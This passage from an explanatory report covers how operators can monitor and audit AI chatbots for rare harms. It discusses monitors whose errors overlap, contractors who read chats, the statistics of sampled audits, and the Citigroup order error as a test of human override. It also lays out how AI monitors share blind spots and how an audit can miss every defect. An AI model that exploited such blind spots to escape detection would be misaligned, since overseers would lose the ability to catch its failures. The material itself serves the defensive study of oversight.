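Developers sometimes use models at several stages of the same project. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on scores from a Claude-based classifier and used language models to grade whether testers had obtained harmful answers. This is practical with hundreds of thousands of test queries, but developers could miss a blind spot that all these models share.

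### When two monitors miss the same cases

An obvious remedy is to add a second monitor and act if either one raises a flag. Suppose each misses 10% of harmful conversations. If their misses are independent, both will miss a given conversation with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If their misses are correlated, the formula has another term:

chance that both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share that each monitor misses and r is the correlation between their misses. With p = 0.1 and r = 0.5:

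0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5%

Of the 1,000 harmful conversations a day in the earlier example, the pair would miss 55 instead of 10. One monitor alone would miss 100, so the second still helps, but only half as much as the operator might have expected.

Some measured correlations between AI judges are at least this high. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on the general set, and 0.60 on the safety set. On the general set, the three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On the safety set, a majority vote of the three was right 68% of the time, slightly below their average individual accuracy.

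Hossain and colleagues also express this as an equivalent number of independent judges:

equivalent number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Five smaller open models, each run with two prompts, served as ten judges. Their average correlation was 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models were equivalent to only 1.4. These figures measure how much independent evidence the votes contain, not how often a majority will be right.

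Earlier research suggests that such overlap is common. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models on multiple-choice questions and on screening job applications. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

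Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models. They measured how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In a simple version of the similarity measure, two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions. If they agree on 91% instead, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, the same correlation as in the example of the two monitors. Goel and colleagues' full measure also considers which wrong answers the models choose and how confident they are. Their study used multiple-choice questions and much older models, and it can't establish why the mistakes converge. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that the problem has continued with recent models.

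Taking a vote among models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models gave the correct answer, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

An operator could ask a person to decide whenever two monitors disagree, but *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement can't reveal an error that every judge makes. With the correlation of 0.5, the two monitors would disagree about 90 of the 1,000 harmful conversations, and a person could review those but wouldn't see the 55 that both monitors missed.

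Monitors that work differently may be less likely to make the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also worked better than combining two classifiers, and used less compute. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and small open ones. Adding five open models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges on the general set from 1.9 to 3.8, although a majority vote of the three best models alone was still the most accurate.

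Monitors with different designs can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper, faster kind of judge, and the language models repeated nearly all of one such judge's confident errors. Some of these shared errors may instead be disagreements with the people who wrote the labels. An operator can find out how much its own monitors' errors overlap only by testing them on cases that people have carefully checked, including some that no monitor flagged.

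### People who read real chats

Companies already pay people to read users' conversations. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation. His article, published by 404 Media on 14 September, draws on leaked documents and prompts. Anthropic confirmed to him that it also uses human review to improve its models. A year earlier, Smith (2025), in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, described similar work on Meta's chatbots.

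The contractors summarise what the user wanted, then criticise several possible replies and rate them from one to seven, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. OpenAI uses their work to make ChatGPT less flattering and stop it presenting itself as human. The contractors' reading is meant to improve future replies, not to find users in danger. It can still correct a problem that automated checks might share with the chatbot, because a person may notice flattery that a similar model would rate highly.

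Expert review is expensive. One contractor earned more than $50 an hour, according to *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT* in The Insider, a Russian news site. At that rate, reading 1% of the 10 million daily conversations in the earlier example would cost about $165,000 a day, or $60 million a year.

The loss of privacy is harder to measure. People use ChatGPT as a therapist or a friend, and one person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor reading them. IBTimes Australia reports that some users in the reviewed conversations had asked ChatGPT to keep what they said confidential. The setting that allows conversations to be reviewed is on by default for ordinary consumer accounts.

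OpenAI doesn't show the contractors usernames, and it runs conversations through software that removes names, addresses and similar details. The company acknowledges that the software can miss unusual identifying information. Contractors also see a summary of the user's past interactions, which may include a location. The summary helps them judge whether a reply suits the user, but it also makes the user easier to recognise. Removing it would protect the user better but leave contractors with less of the context that matters when harm builds up over weeks. Another drawback of anonymity is that a contractor who reads a desperate message doesn't know who sent it.

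According to The Insider, Anthropic uses human review only for users who have turned on a setting that lets it use their conversations to improve its models. This respects users' wishes better, but people who agree may differ from those who don't. Someone who confides in a chatbot about an eating disorder may be less willing to share the conversation, and reviewers would then see too few of the cases where mistakes do the most harm.

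## What a sampled audit can prove about rare failures

Experts who read a sample of conversations can find problems that a monitor misses. Operators also want to use such samples to show that serious failures are rare, but showing this takes far more reading than most people expect.

### A clean sample and the rule of three

Suppose reviewers read 1,000 conversations, picked at random from the chatbot's 10 million a day, and find nothing harmful. They may just have been lucky. A short calculation gives the highest rate of harm that is still plausible:

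1. If a share p of all conversations is harmful, a random conversation is harmless with probability 1 − p.
2. A sample of n conversations is entirely harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small.
3. That probability falls to 5% when np equals about 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05.
4. The upper bound is therefore p = 3/n.

If an audit finds no failures in a random sample of n cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, a sample of that size would contain at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

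If a sample of 1,000 conversations contains no harmful ones, the upper bound on the harmful rate is 0.3%, so there could still be as many as 30,000 harmful conversations a day. The true number in the example is 1,000 a day, which is a serious problem, but a sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about 90% of the time.

Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and regulators now expect companies to apply it. The rule gives an upper limit on how common a side effect could be, so anyone who reads it as an estimate may think an unseen side effect is more common than it is.

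To show that failures are ten times rarer, reviewers must read ten times as many conversations. The table is based on two minutes per conversation and the 555 reviewers from the earlier example, who together can read for about 3,330 hours a day.

| Rate the operator wants to rule out | Clean reviews needed | Hours of reading | Time for 555 reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 | Under an hour |
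| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 | A third of a day |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 100 million | 82 years |

Even these figures are optimistic, because a system has to be much better than the bound to pass reliably. A chatbot with a true rate of 1 harmful conversation in 10 million would still fail the third test about a quarter of the time, because the sample of 3 million would include at least one. If reviewers find exactly one, they need about 4.7 million conversations in total to support the same claim.

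### Why the share of traffic hardly matters

A company that says it audits 1% of its traffic has left out the number that matters. The typical error of an estimate from a random sample is:

standard error = √[p(1 − p)/n] × √(1 − n/N)

Here n is the sample size and N is the total number of conversations. The share n/N appears only in the last term. For a 1% sample, that term is √0.99, or 0.995, so it shrinks the error by half a percent.

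If a small service with 100,000 conversations a day audits 1% of them, its reviewers read 1,000, and finding no failures rules out failure rates above 0.3%. If the chatbot with 10 million conversations a day audits the same share, its reviewers read 100,000, and finding no failures rules out rates above 0.003%, a bound a hundred times tighter. Total traffic does matter in practice, since a failure rate of 0.3% means 300 conversations a day at the small service and 30,000 at the large one.

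The same arithmetic applies to feeds. Reviewers would have to judge about 650,000 views in a simple random sample to get a range as narrow as YouTube's 0.16 to 0.18%, though a better sampling design could reduce that number.

### When nearly every flag is false

An operator can save effort by having a monitor choose what reviewers read. Suppose the monitor has a sensitivity of 99%, so it catches 99 of every 100 harmful conversations, and a false-positive rate of 1%, so it wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 100. On an ordinary day:

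- It flags 990 of the 1,000 harmful conversations.
- It also flags 1% of the 9,999,000 harmless ones, or 99,990.

That makes about 101,000 flags a day, of which fewer than 1% are correct. The monitor is accurate by most standards, but harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones so heavily that even a small false-positive rate produces many false alarms. To make half the flags correct, developers would have to cut that rate to about 0.01% without losing sensitivity.

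OpenAI acknowledges this problem in its own measurements of unsafe conversations. It compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations.

Such a monitor is still useful to reviewers. Reading every conversation it flags takes about as long as reading a random 1% of traffic, but finds 990 harmful conversations instead of 10. However, reviewers cannot tell from the flagged conversations alone how many harmful ones the monitor missed.

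### Sampling the flagged and the unflagged

The solution is a stratified audit, in which reviewers read a random sample from each group. They multiply the share of harmful conversations in each sample by the size of its group, then add the results. With 100,000 reviews, the operator has three main options:

| What reviewers read | Harmful conversations they find | Plausible daily total (the truth is 1,000) |
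| --- | --- | --- |
| A random 1% of all traffic | About 10 | 480 to 1,840 |
| Flagged conversations only | About 980 | At least 980, with no upper limit |
| 50,000 flagged and 50,000 unflagged | About 490 | 930 to 1,650 |

In the last design, almost all the uncertainty comes from the unflagged group. Reviewers read half of the flagged conversations, so they can estimate that group's harmful total to within about 60. They also read 50,000 of the 9.9 million unflagged conversations and probably find no harmful ones. By the rule of three, the unflagged group could still contain nearly 600 harmful conversations, although the true number is 10.

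This audit therefore can't confirm that the monitor's sensitivity is 99%. If the monitor had caught 990 harmful conversations and missed 600, its sensitivity would be only 62%, and the audit could easily have produced the same result. To show that the monitor misses fewer than 100 harmful conversations a day, reviewers would need to check about 300,000 unflagged conversations and find none harmful, which would take the whole team three days.

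The best way to divide the reviews between flagged and unflagged conversations depends on the monitor's sensitivity. The error is smallest when each group's share of the reviews is proportional to its size multiplied by √[p(1 − p)], where p is the rate of harm in that group. At a sensitivity of 99%, the split is almost exactly even. At 90%, about three-quarters of the reviews should go to the unflagged group. Since the operator doesn't know the sensitivity beforehand, it is safer to review more unflagged conversations than the monitor's presumed sensitivity would require.

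An audit that reviews only flagged cases can miss every defect. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automated gate meant to stop bad versions flagged nothing, while people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects. Some of these defects, such as losing track of what is in the customer's cart, only show up across several messages.

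The AI judge behind the agent had recorded many problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about carts or order confirmations, but it scored 113 of them under "brand voice" because its form had no better category, and the gate never used those scores. The study was small, the company was evaluating its own product, and much of the failure came from badly connected parts of the system. Still, only people who read unflagged conversations could have discovered it.

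### When the reviewers are wrong

The calculations so far assume that reviewers recognise every harmful conversation they read. If they recognise only 70%, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(0.7n), and ruling out a rate of 1 in a million takes 4.3 million clean reviews. Medical research has the same problem, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who sees a report of no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

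False alarms distort the result even more. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly mark one harmless conversation in 1,000. In a random sample of 100,000, they would mark 9 of the 10 harmful conversations and about 100 harmless ones. The operator would report 10,900 harmful conversations a day, nearly eleven times the true number.

Epidemiologists correct for such errors with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it from the two ways a case can end up marked as positive:

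apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (apparent rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, (0.00109 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) gives the correct rate, 0.0001, but only because the reviewers' error rates are known exactly. If the operator had measured the reviewers' false-positive rate as 0.11% instead of 0.10%, the corrected rate would be below zero. To measure the false-positive rate to within 0.005 percentage points, the operator would need about 1.5 million conversations already known to be harmless.

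The correction sometimes produces negative rates in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to estimate how often AI recommenders suggest items that aren't in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the false-positive rate was estimated from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected figures fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier with a false-positive rate of 3.2% and set the corrected figure to zero whenever the apparent rate was lower than that. Setting negative figures to zero is reasonable for common events, but a harm that affects 0.01% of conversations could be reported as zero.

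*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the formula also becomes unstable when a judge is barely better than chance, because the denominator is then close to zero. The formula cannot give a useful estimate if the judge flags no cases, as happened in Zhang and colleagues' study.

For rare harms, reducing review errors is more practical than correcting for them. A panel can recheck the 109 conversations that the first reviewers marked, which takes a few hours and should remove most false alarms. To measure what reviewers miss, the operator can add known harmful conversations to their queue and count how many they catch.

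### What OpenAI measured

The best-known public estimates of rare events in chatbot use are those that OpenAI published in October 2025:

| Sign in the user's messages | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The shares of users are three to seven times as high as the shares of messages, because one message in a week can be enough for a user to count. The definitions also differ. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs. A company that promised to keep such signs below 1 in 1,000 would meet that limit if it counted messages but not if it counted users.

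These estimates are provisional, and OpenAI gives no margins of error, so an outsider can't tell whether a change from 0.15% to 0.12% next year would be real.

The 71 to 77% agreement among OpenAI's clinicians gives a rough idea of how often reviewers are wrong. If every reply had one right rating, and each clinician independently gave it with probability a, two clinicians would agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 74% would then mean each clinician was right about 85% of the time. If reviewers misjudged 15% of ordinary conversations, a sample of 100,000 would produce 15,000 false alarms alongside about 10 real cases.

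Real reviewers would do much better than that, because OpenAI chose difficult conversations and reviewers would rarely disagree about ordinary ones, such as a request for a soup recipe. But an estimate of a rare harm depends mostly on the difficult conversations. Some of these may have no right answer, in which case the Rogan-Gladen correction can't recover one. The operator can at least define a harmful reply, for example as one that two of three clinicians call harmful, and use the same definition in every audit.

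### Correcting a monitor with a small expert sample

Monitors can score every conversation, but operators can't assume the scores are accurate. In OpenAI's automated tests on difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the share of bad replies fell from 50% to 3% between two versions of GPT-5. Clinicians found 42% fewer bad replies from the newer version than from GPT-4o. Because the two comparisons used different older models, they don't show whether the automated scores were wrong. To check the scores, OpenAI would need both automated and clinician ratings of the same conversations.

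Prediction-powered inference combines the two. The method, described by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses a monitor's scores on all N cases and expert labels on a random sample of n:

estimate = average score over all N cases − average of (score − expert label) over the n cases

The second average measures how much too high or too low the monitor's scores are. Subtracting it removes the monitor's bias, however bad the monitor is.

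Suppose an operator wants to know how often its chatbot flatters users. A monitor flags 13% of all 10 million conversations. Experts then read a random 1,000:

| | Experts say flattering | Experts say not flattering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor flags | 90 | 30 |
| Monitor doesn't flag | 10 | 870 |

In the sample, the monitor flagged 120 conversations and the experts flagged 100, so the monitor's rate was too high by 2 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 13% − 2%, or 11%.

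The 95% confidence interval is:

estimate ± 1.96 × √[(variance of score − label)/n + (variance of score)/N]

With N at 10 million, the second term is negligible. The variance of the differences is 0.0396, which gives a margin of 1.2 percentage points. The experts' labels alone would give an estimate of 10%, and their variance of 0.09 would make the margin 1.9 points. Adding the monitor's scores narrows the margin as much as about 1,270 more expert reviews would.

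This advantage disappears when the harm is rare. The monitor in the main example wrongly flags 1% of conversations, so its errors are about a hundred times as common as harmful conversations. With 100,000 expert reviews, the basic method would estimate the daily total to within about 6,200 harmful conversations. Using only the experts' labels would reduce that margin to about 620.

A refinement in *PPI++* (2023) prevents this by choosing how much weight to give the monitor:

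estimate = average expert label + λ × (average score over all cases − average score in the sample)

A λ of 1 gives the original method, and a λ of 0 ignores the monitor. For a yes-or-no label, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the best λ, which is about 0.01 in the main example. At that value, the monitor doesn't make the estimate worse, but it barely improves it. A stratified audit makes better use of the same monitor because reviewers can spend half their time on a stratum where harmful conversations are a hundred times as common.

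Chen and colleagues also show that, for large samples, prediction-powered estimates vary less than those from the Rogan-Gladen correction. The older correction's practical advantage is that an operator can in principle measure a monitor's error rates once and reuse them for the next version of the chatbot. This assumes the monitor makes the same mistakes on both versions, which is risky if the new one writes differently.

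Both methods need trustworthy expert labels. Prediction-powered inference also needs a random sample of the same traffic that the monitor scores, so a sample of users who agreed to have their conversations read doesn't qualify. Experts should label conversations without seeing the monitor's verdict. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form showed the AI judge's answer, which could pull people's labels towards it and make the judge look better than it was.

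A correct total also doesn't mean that the monitor is right about individual conversations. In the flattery example, it was wrong about 40 of the 1,000, but 10 misses cancelled out 10 of the 30 false alarms in the total.

### The limits described in 1993

Aircraft engineers have faced an extreme version of this problem for decades. Some flight software is supposed to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Two papers published in 1993 both concluded that testing could not demonstrate such a low failure rate.

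*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for 10 billion hours before it failed. Engineers who tested 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

They then considered two shortcuts. Engineers can fix each bug as they find it and extrapolate from the improvement, but the remaining bugs become harder to find. For one program, the extrapolation required removing 23 bugs, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

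Alternatively, several teams can write separate versions of the program, and the system can use the output that most versions agree on. If each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in 10 billion hours. But if they fail together once in 10 million hours, a test could run for 100 years without a joint failure. An experiment with 27 versions of one program found far more shared failures than independence would predict. The same problem affects pairs of monitors.

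Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with evidence. They showed that someone who starts with no knowledge of a program and watches it run for t hours without failure should expect:

chance of surviving another s hours = t / (t + s)

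After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, and only about one chance in 1,000 of running another million. A good record with earlier projects doesn't help much. If a company's method has succeeded on all eight of its previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the ninth will succeed is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%, which is far from the near-certainty that flight software needs.

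Fast systems avoid part of this difficulty because they produce cases quickly. A trading algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second makes 3 million decisions in 50 minutes. The bottleneck is deciding whether each one was right. Butler and Finelli had already noted that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that doubts had shifted to whether the program that judges the results could be trusted. A chatbot's operator likewise has to establish whether the monitor that judges the chatbot's outputs can be trusted.

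### Prior evidence and design arguments

Engineers who accept the 1993 arithmetic have looked for evidence besides test results. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them use partial prior knowledge without assuming more than they know. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies this method to self-driving cars. In the paper, an engineer might begin with 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Many detailed beliefs about the failure rate fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

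For the chatbot, suppose earlier evidence makes the operator 90% confident that the rate of some severe harm is at most 1 in 10 million. The operator wants to be 95% confident that it is at most 1 in a million. The most pessimistic belief puts 90% of the probability at exactly 1 in 10 million and the other 10% just above 1 in a million. After n clean reviews, the operator's confidence is:

0.9 × e^(−n/10,000,000) / [0.9 × e^(−n/10,000,000) + 0.1 × e^(−n/1,000,000)]

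Confidence reaches 95% after about 830,000 clean reviews, compared with 3 million under the rule of three. An operator starting at 50% confidence would need about 3.3 million, so weak prior evidence doesn't reduce the number of reviews. The Bayesian 95% is the probability that the claim is true, while the 95% in the rule of three is how often the audit would catch a bad system.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that high prior confidence could make the required amount of testing feasible. Critics can fairly ask what justifies the 90% prior confidence. Littlewood and Strigini insisted that strong prior beliefs need a scientific basis, which a developer's faith in its training methods does not provide.

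The track record of an earlier version is a better source. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent methods that count safe operation before a software change as evidence that the new version is safe, assuming the change was an improvement. Other methods widen a release in stages as evidence accumulates, so that few people are exposed while little is known. Assuming improvement is harder to justify for a chatbot, because retraining can make it worse in unexpected ways.

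A design argument is meant to show that a failure can't happen. Engineers might prove that a short program which rejects orders above €100,000 contains no faults, and even extensive testing would add little to a sound proof. Littlewood and Strigini came to think that this kind of evidence deserved more attention as a basis for estimating the probability that software is perfect. Nobody can offer such a proof for a large language model's output.

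Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* questions the requirement itself. He accepts that testing alone can't show software such as flight controls is safe enough. But a failure causes harm only if nothing else prevents it. If a chatbot gives wrongful payment instructions once in 10,000 conversations, and separate software blocks 99.9% of those instructions, a wrongful payment happens once in 10 million conversations. The operator could test each part at a reasonable cost, provided the two don't fail on the same cases.

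According to Littlewood and Strigini, some people used the 1993 argument to defend certification based on good practice alone, arguing that nobody could demonstrate the required rate anyway. Littlewood and Strigini rejected that conclusion and said they had never claimed a fixed numerical limit. The rate an engineer can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for.

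### Clusters, drift and repeated looks

The rule of three assumes that the reviewed cases are independent, and audits can violate this assumption in several ways.

**Clusters.** Harmful conversations often come from the same users or concern the same topic. If reviewers pick 5,000 users and read 20 conversations from each, they learn less than they would from 100,000 conversations sampled independently. The earlier correction for AI judges that share errors applies here too. If the correlation between conversations from the same user is 0.5, the correction divides the sample size by 1 + 19 × 0.5, or 10.5, so the 100,000 reviews provide as much information as about 9,500 independent ones.

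The operator can avoid this by picking individual conversations at random from the whole day's traffic. A random sample of Tuesday's conversations gives a valid estimate for Tuesday, even if the harm is highly clustered. The estimate is less reliable for Wednesday, when a news story or a viral prompt could set off hundreds of similar failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) addresses a related problem by allowing the chance of a failure to depend on whether the previous test failed.

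An audit proves less about each version of a system if the system changes while the audit is under way. The 555 reviewers take a month to audit 3 million conversations. If the operator updates the model about every week, they might read only about 750,000 conversations with each of four versions, and the bound for any one version is then 4 in a million rather than 1 in a million. Users change too, and a version that was safe in September may attract people with different problems in December. Butler and Finelli pointed out that a failure rate that changes over time needs more testing than a constant one, because engineers have to estimate it separately for each period.

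**Repeated looks.** Suppose a chatbot's true failure rate is at the bound, so each weekly audit has a 5% chance of being clean. A team that keeps auditing until it gets a clean week, then announces success, has a 64% chance of doing so within 20 weeks. The same problem arises if the team audits 20 separate groups of users and reports only the clean ones. The operator can prevent this by fixing the sample size in advance and counting every audit. If it wants to check results continuously, it can use sequential methods, which account for repeated looks but give wider intervals.

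### What would settle the question for a particular system

An operator can work out whether a sampled audit is feasible before reviewing any cases. To do this, it must define the harm, choose what to count, decide how many failures it can tolerate, and estimate how long an expert needs to judge each case. After the audit, it should publish the result with the reviewers' measured error rates and say which version of the system these apply to.

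A sampled audit of the chatbot can readily show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations are harmful if the true rate is several times lower. A company with a large budget could also test for a rate of 1 in a million, but it could hardly do so for every weekly update.

For a feed, the natural unit to count is one user's month, because the harm from dieting videos builds up. If an expert needs an hour to assess one teenager's month, assessing 3,000 months takes 3,000 hours. If all of them are clean, the audit rules out rates of harm above 1 in 1,000. On a service with five million teenage users, up to 5,000 could still be harmed.

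A trading firm can use a program to check whether every order stays within its limits, so it doesn't need to sample for that. But it needs experts to judge whether a series of ordinary-looking orders was manipulative. At 20 minutes per series, one expert would need about 167 working days to rule out a rate of manipulative series above 1 in 1,000.

If a sampled audit can't show that failures are as rare as required, adding reviewers won't help. A bank that lets a chatbot make payments might want fewer than one wrongful transfer in a billion conversations. Showing this would take 82 years of reviews with no wrongful transfers found. The bank could instead use separate software to cap each payment at €100, and test that software.

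## Whether reviewers with the power to override catch errors

A sampled audit can estimate how often a system fails, but it can't stop a failure in progress. Supporters of human intervention rely on a trained person to do so, so their case depends on how often such people catch errors in practice. One of the most detailed records comes from a trading desk at Citigroup in London.

### Citigroup's order of 2 May 2022

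Two British regulators investigated the error and published their findings in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). The PRA (Prudential Regulation Authority) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms.

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge. The trader mistakenly typed 58 million into the order system's field for units of a share index. Each unit was worth nearly $7,700, so the system created a basket of orders to sell 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

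The trader checked the basket's value before sending it, but the field that should have shown the value had lost its price feed. The field used −1 as the price, so it displayed −58 million. The trader expected to see 58 million and clicked "Execute". Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

At 8:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings. It showed only 18 lines at a time, so reading them all would have meant going through 40 screens. By the PRA's count, 65 warnings concerned hard blocks and the rest soft blocks, which the trader could override. One soft block covered any basket worth more than $100 million. It triggered, but without market data the system couldn't calculate the total, and the warning at the bottom of the list gave no value. The pop-up had one button to cancel everything and another to override all the soft warnings at once. The trader overrode them without scrolling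 down.

A second pop-up showed the value of the orders that remained, about $196 billion, or over 3,000 times the intended amount. The trader clicked "OK". The FCA traces what happened to the basket:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444bn |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248bn |
| Sent to the algorithmic trading system | 291 | $196bn |
| Rejected by that system | 7 | $7bn |
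| Suspended after they began to trade | 242 | $163bn |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Sold | Parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

The PRA's 65 hard-block warnings and the FCA's 58 stopped orders are compatible, because some orders may have broken two limits.

Two teams were monitoring trading that morning. One was covering for the desk that normally watched these orders, which was on leave. Within six seconds, the covering team received 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million. Its staff couldn't have read them all in that time, but the screen showed that they all came from one trader, and the staff didn't escalate them in the next 14 minutes. When share prices fell, they called other trading desks and read newswires to find out why.

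The other team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about the basket. The PRA's summary calls these suspension alerts, meaning that an automatic control had paused an order, while the FCA calls them information alerts. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the error after opening a separate risk system at 9:07 to check a colleague's booking. The trader expected a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if shares rose, but the system showed an $800 million position in the opposite direction, and it was growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the basket at 9:10:30, about 15 minutes after entering it. Citigroup lost $48 million and paid the two regulators about £62 million in fines. It didn't dispute the FCA's findings, according to the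 FCA (2024).

Automatic controls stopped $418 billion of the $444 billion, or 94%. The trader's cancellation stopped up to $24.6 billion more, so having a person who could intervene did limit the damage. But the trader had missed the error despite 711 warnings, and found it only after seeing a single number from a separate system that contradicted a specific expectation. The value the trader had checked earlier only repeated the typing mistake with a minus sign.

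### When a person improves on the machine

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents, more than half of them laws or bills, and compared the human oversight they require with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that the vast majority of this research suggests people can't reliably perform this oversight. He proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, a government agency should have to publish evidence that its form of oversight works.

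Green uses "oversight" to mean a judgement on a single case, such as a judge's decision whether to follow a risk score. A trading supervisor has far less time than a judge, but her task is easier if she only needs to notice that something has gone badly wrong.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI performed alone and together. In more than 95% of the combinations they studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer with the power to override does. On average, the combinations performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

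Combining people and AI beat either alone by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone by 0.54.

Two tasks from the same set of experiments illustrate this. The AI was right 73% of the time on both:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
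| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. This fits the results, but the experiments didn't test it directly.

The pattern has held with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. The combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this is only an association. Just 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so there is less evidence on whether people improve on the AI than the number of papers suggests. The researchers describe their checks of the agents' work as small.

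These averages are a reason to worry about having people second-guess an accurate monitor on every case, but they are weaker evidence about emergencies. A reviewer who makes slightly worse decisions on thousands of ordinary orders could still be worth employing if she stops one order for $444 billion, yet average accuracy gives that order the same weight as any other. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) adds that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks, so their results may not apply to a real trading desk or moderation team.

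### Reviewers who believe a false alarm

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that researchers divide the mistakes caused by automation bias into two kinds. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

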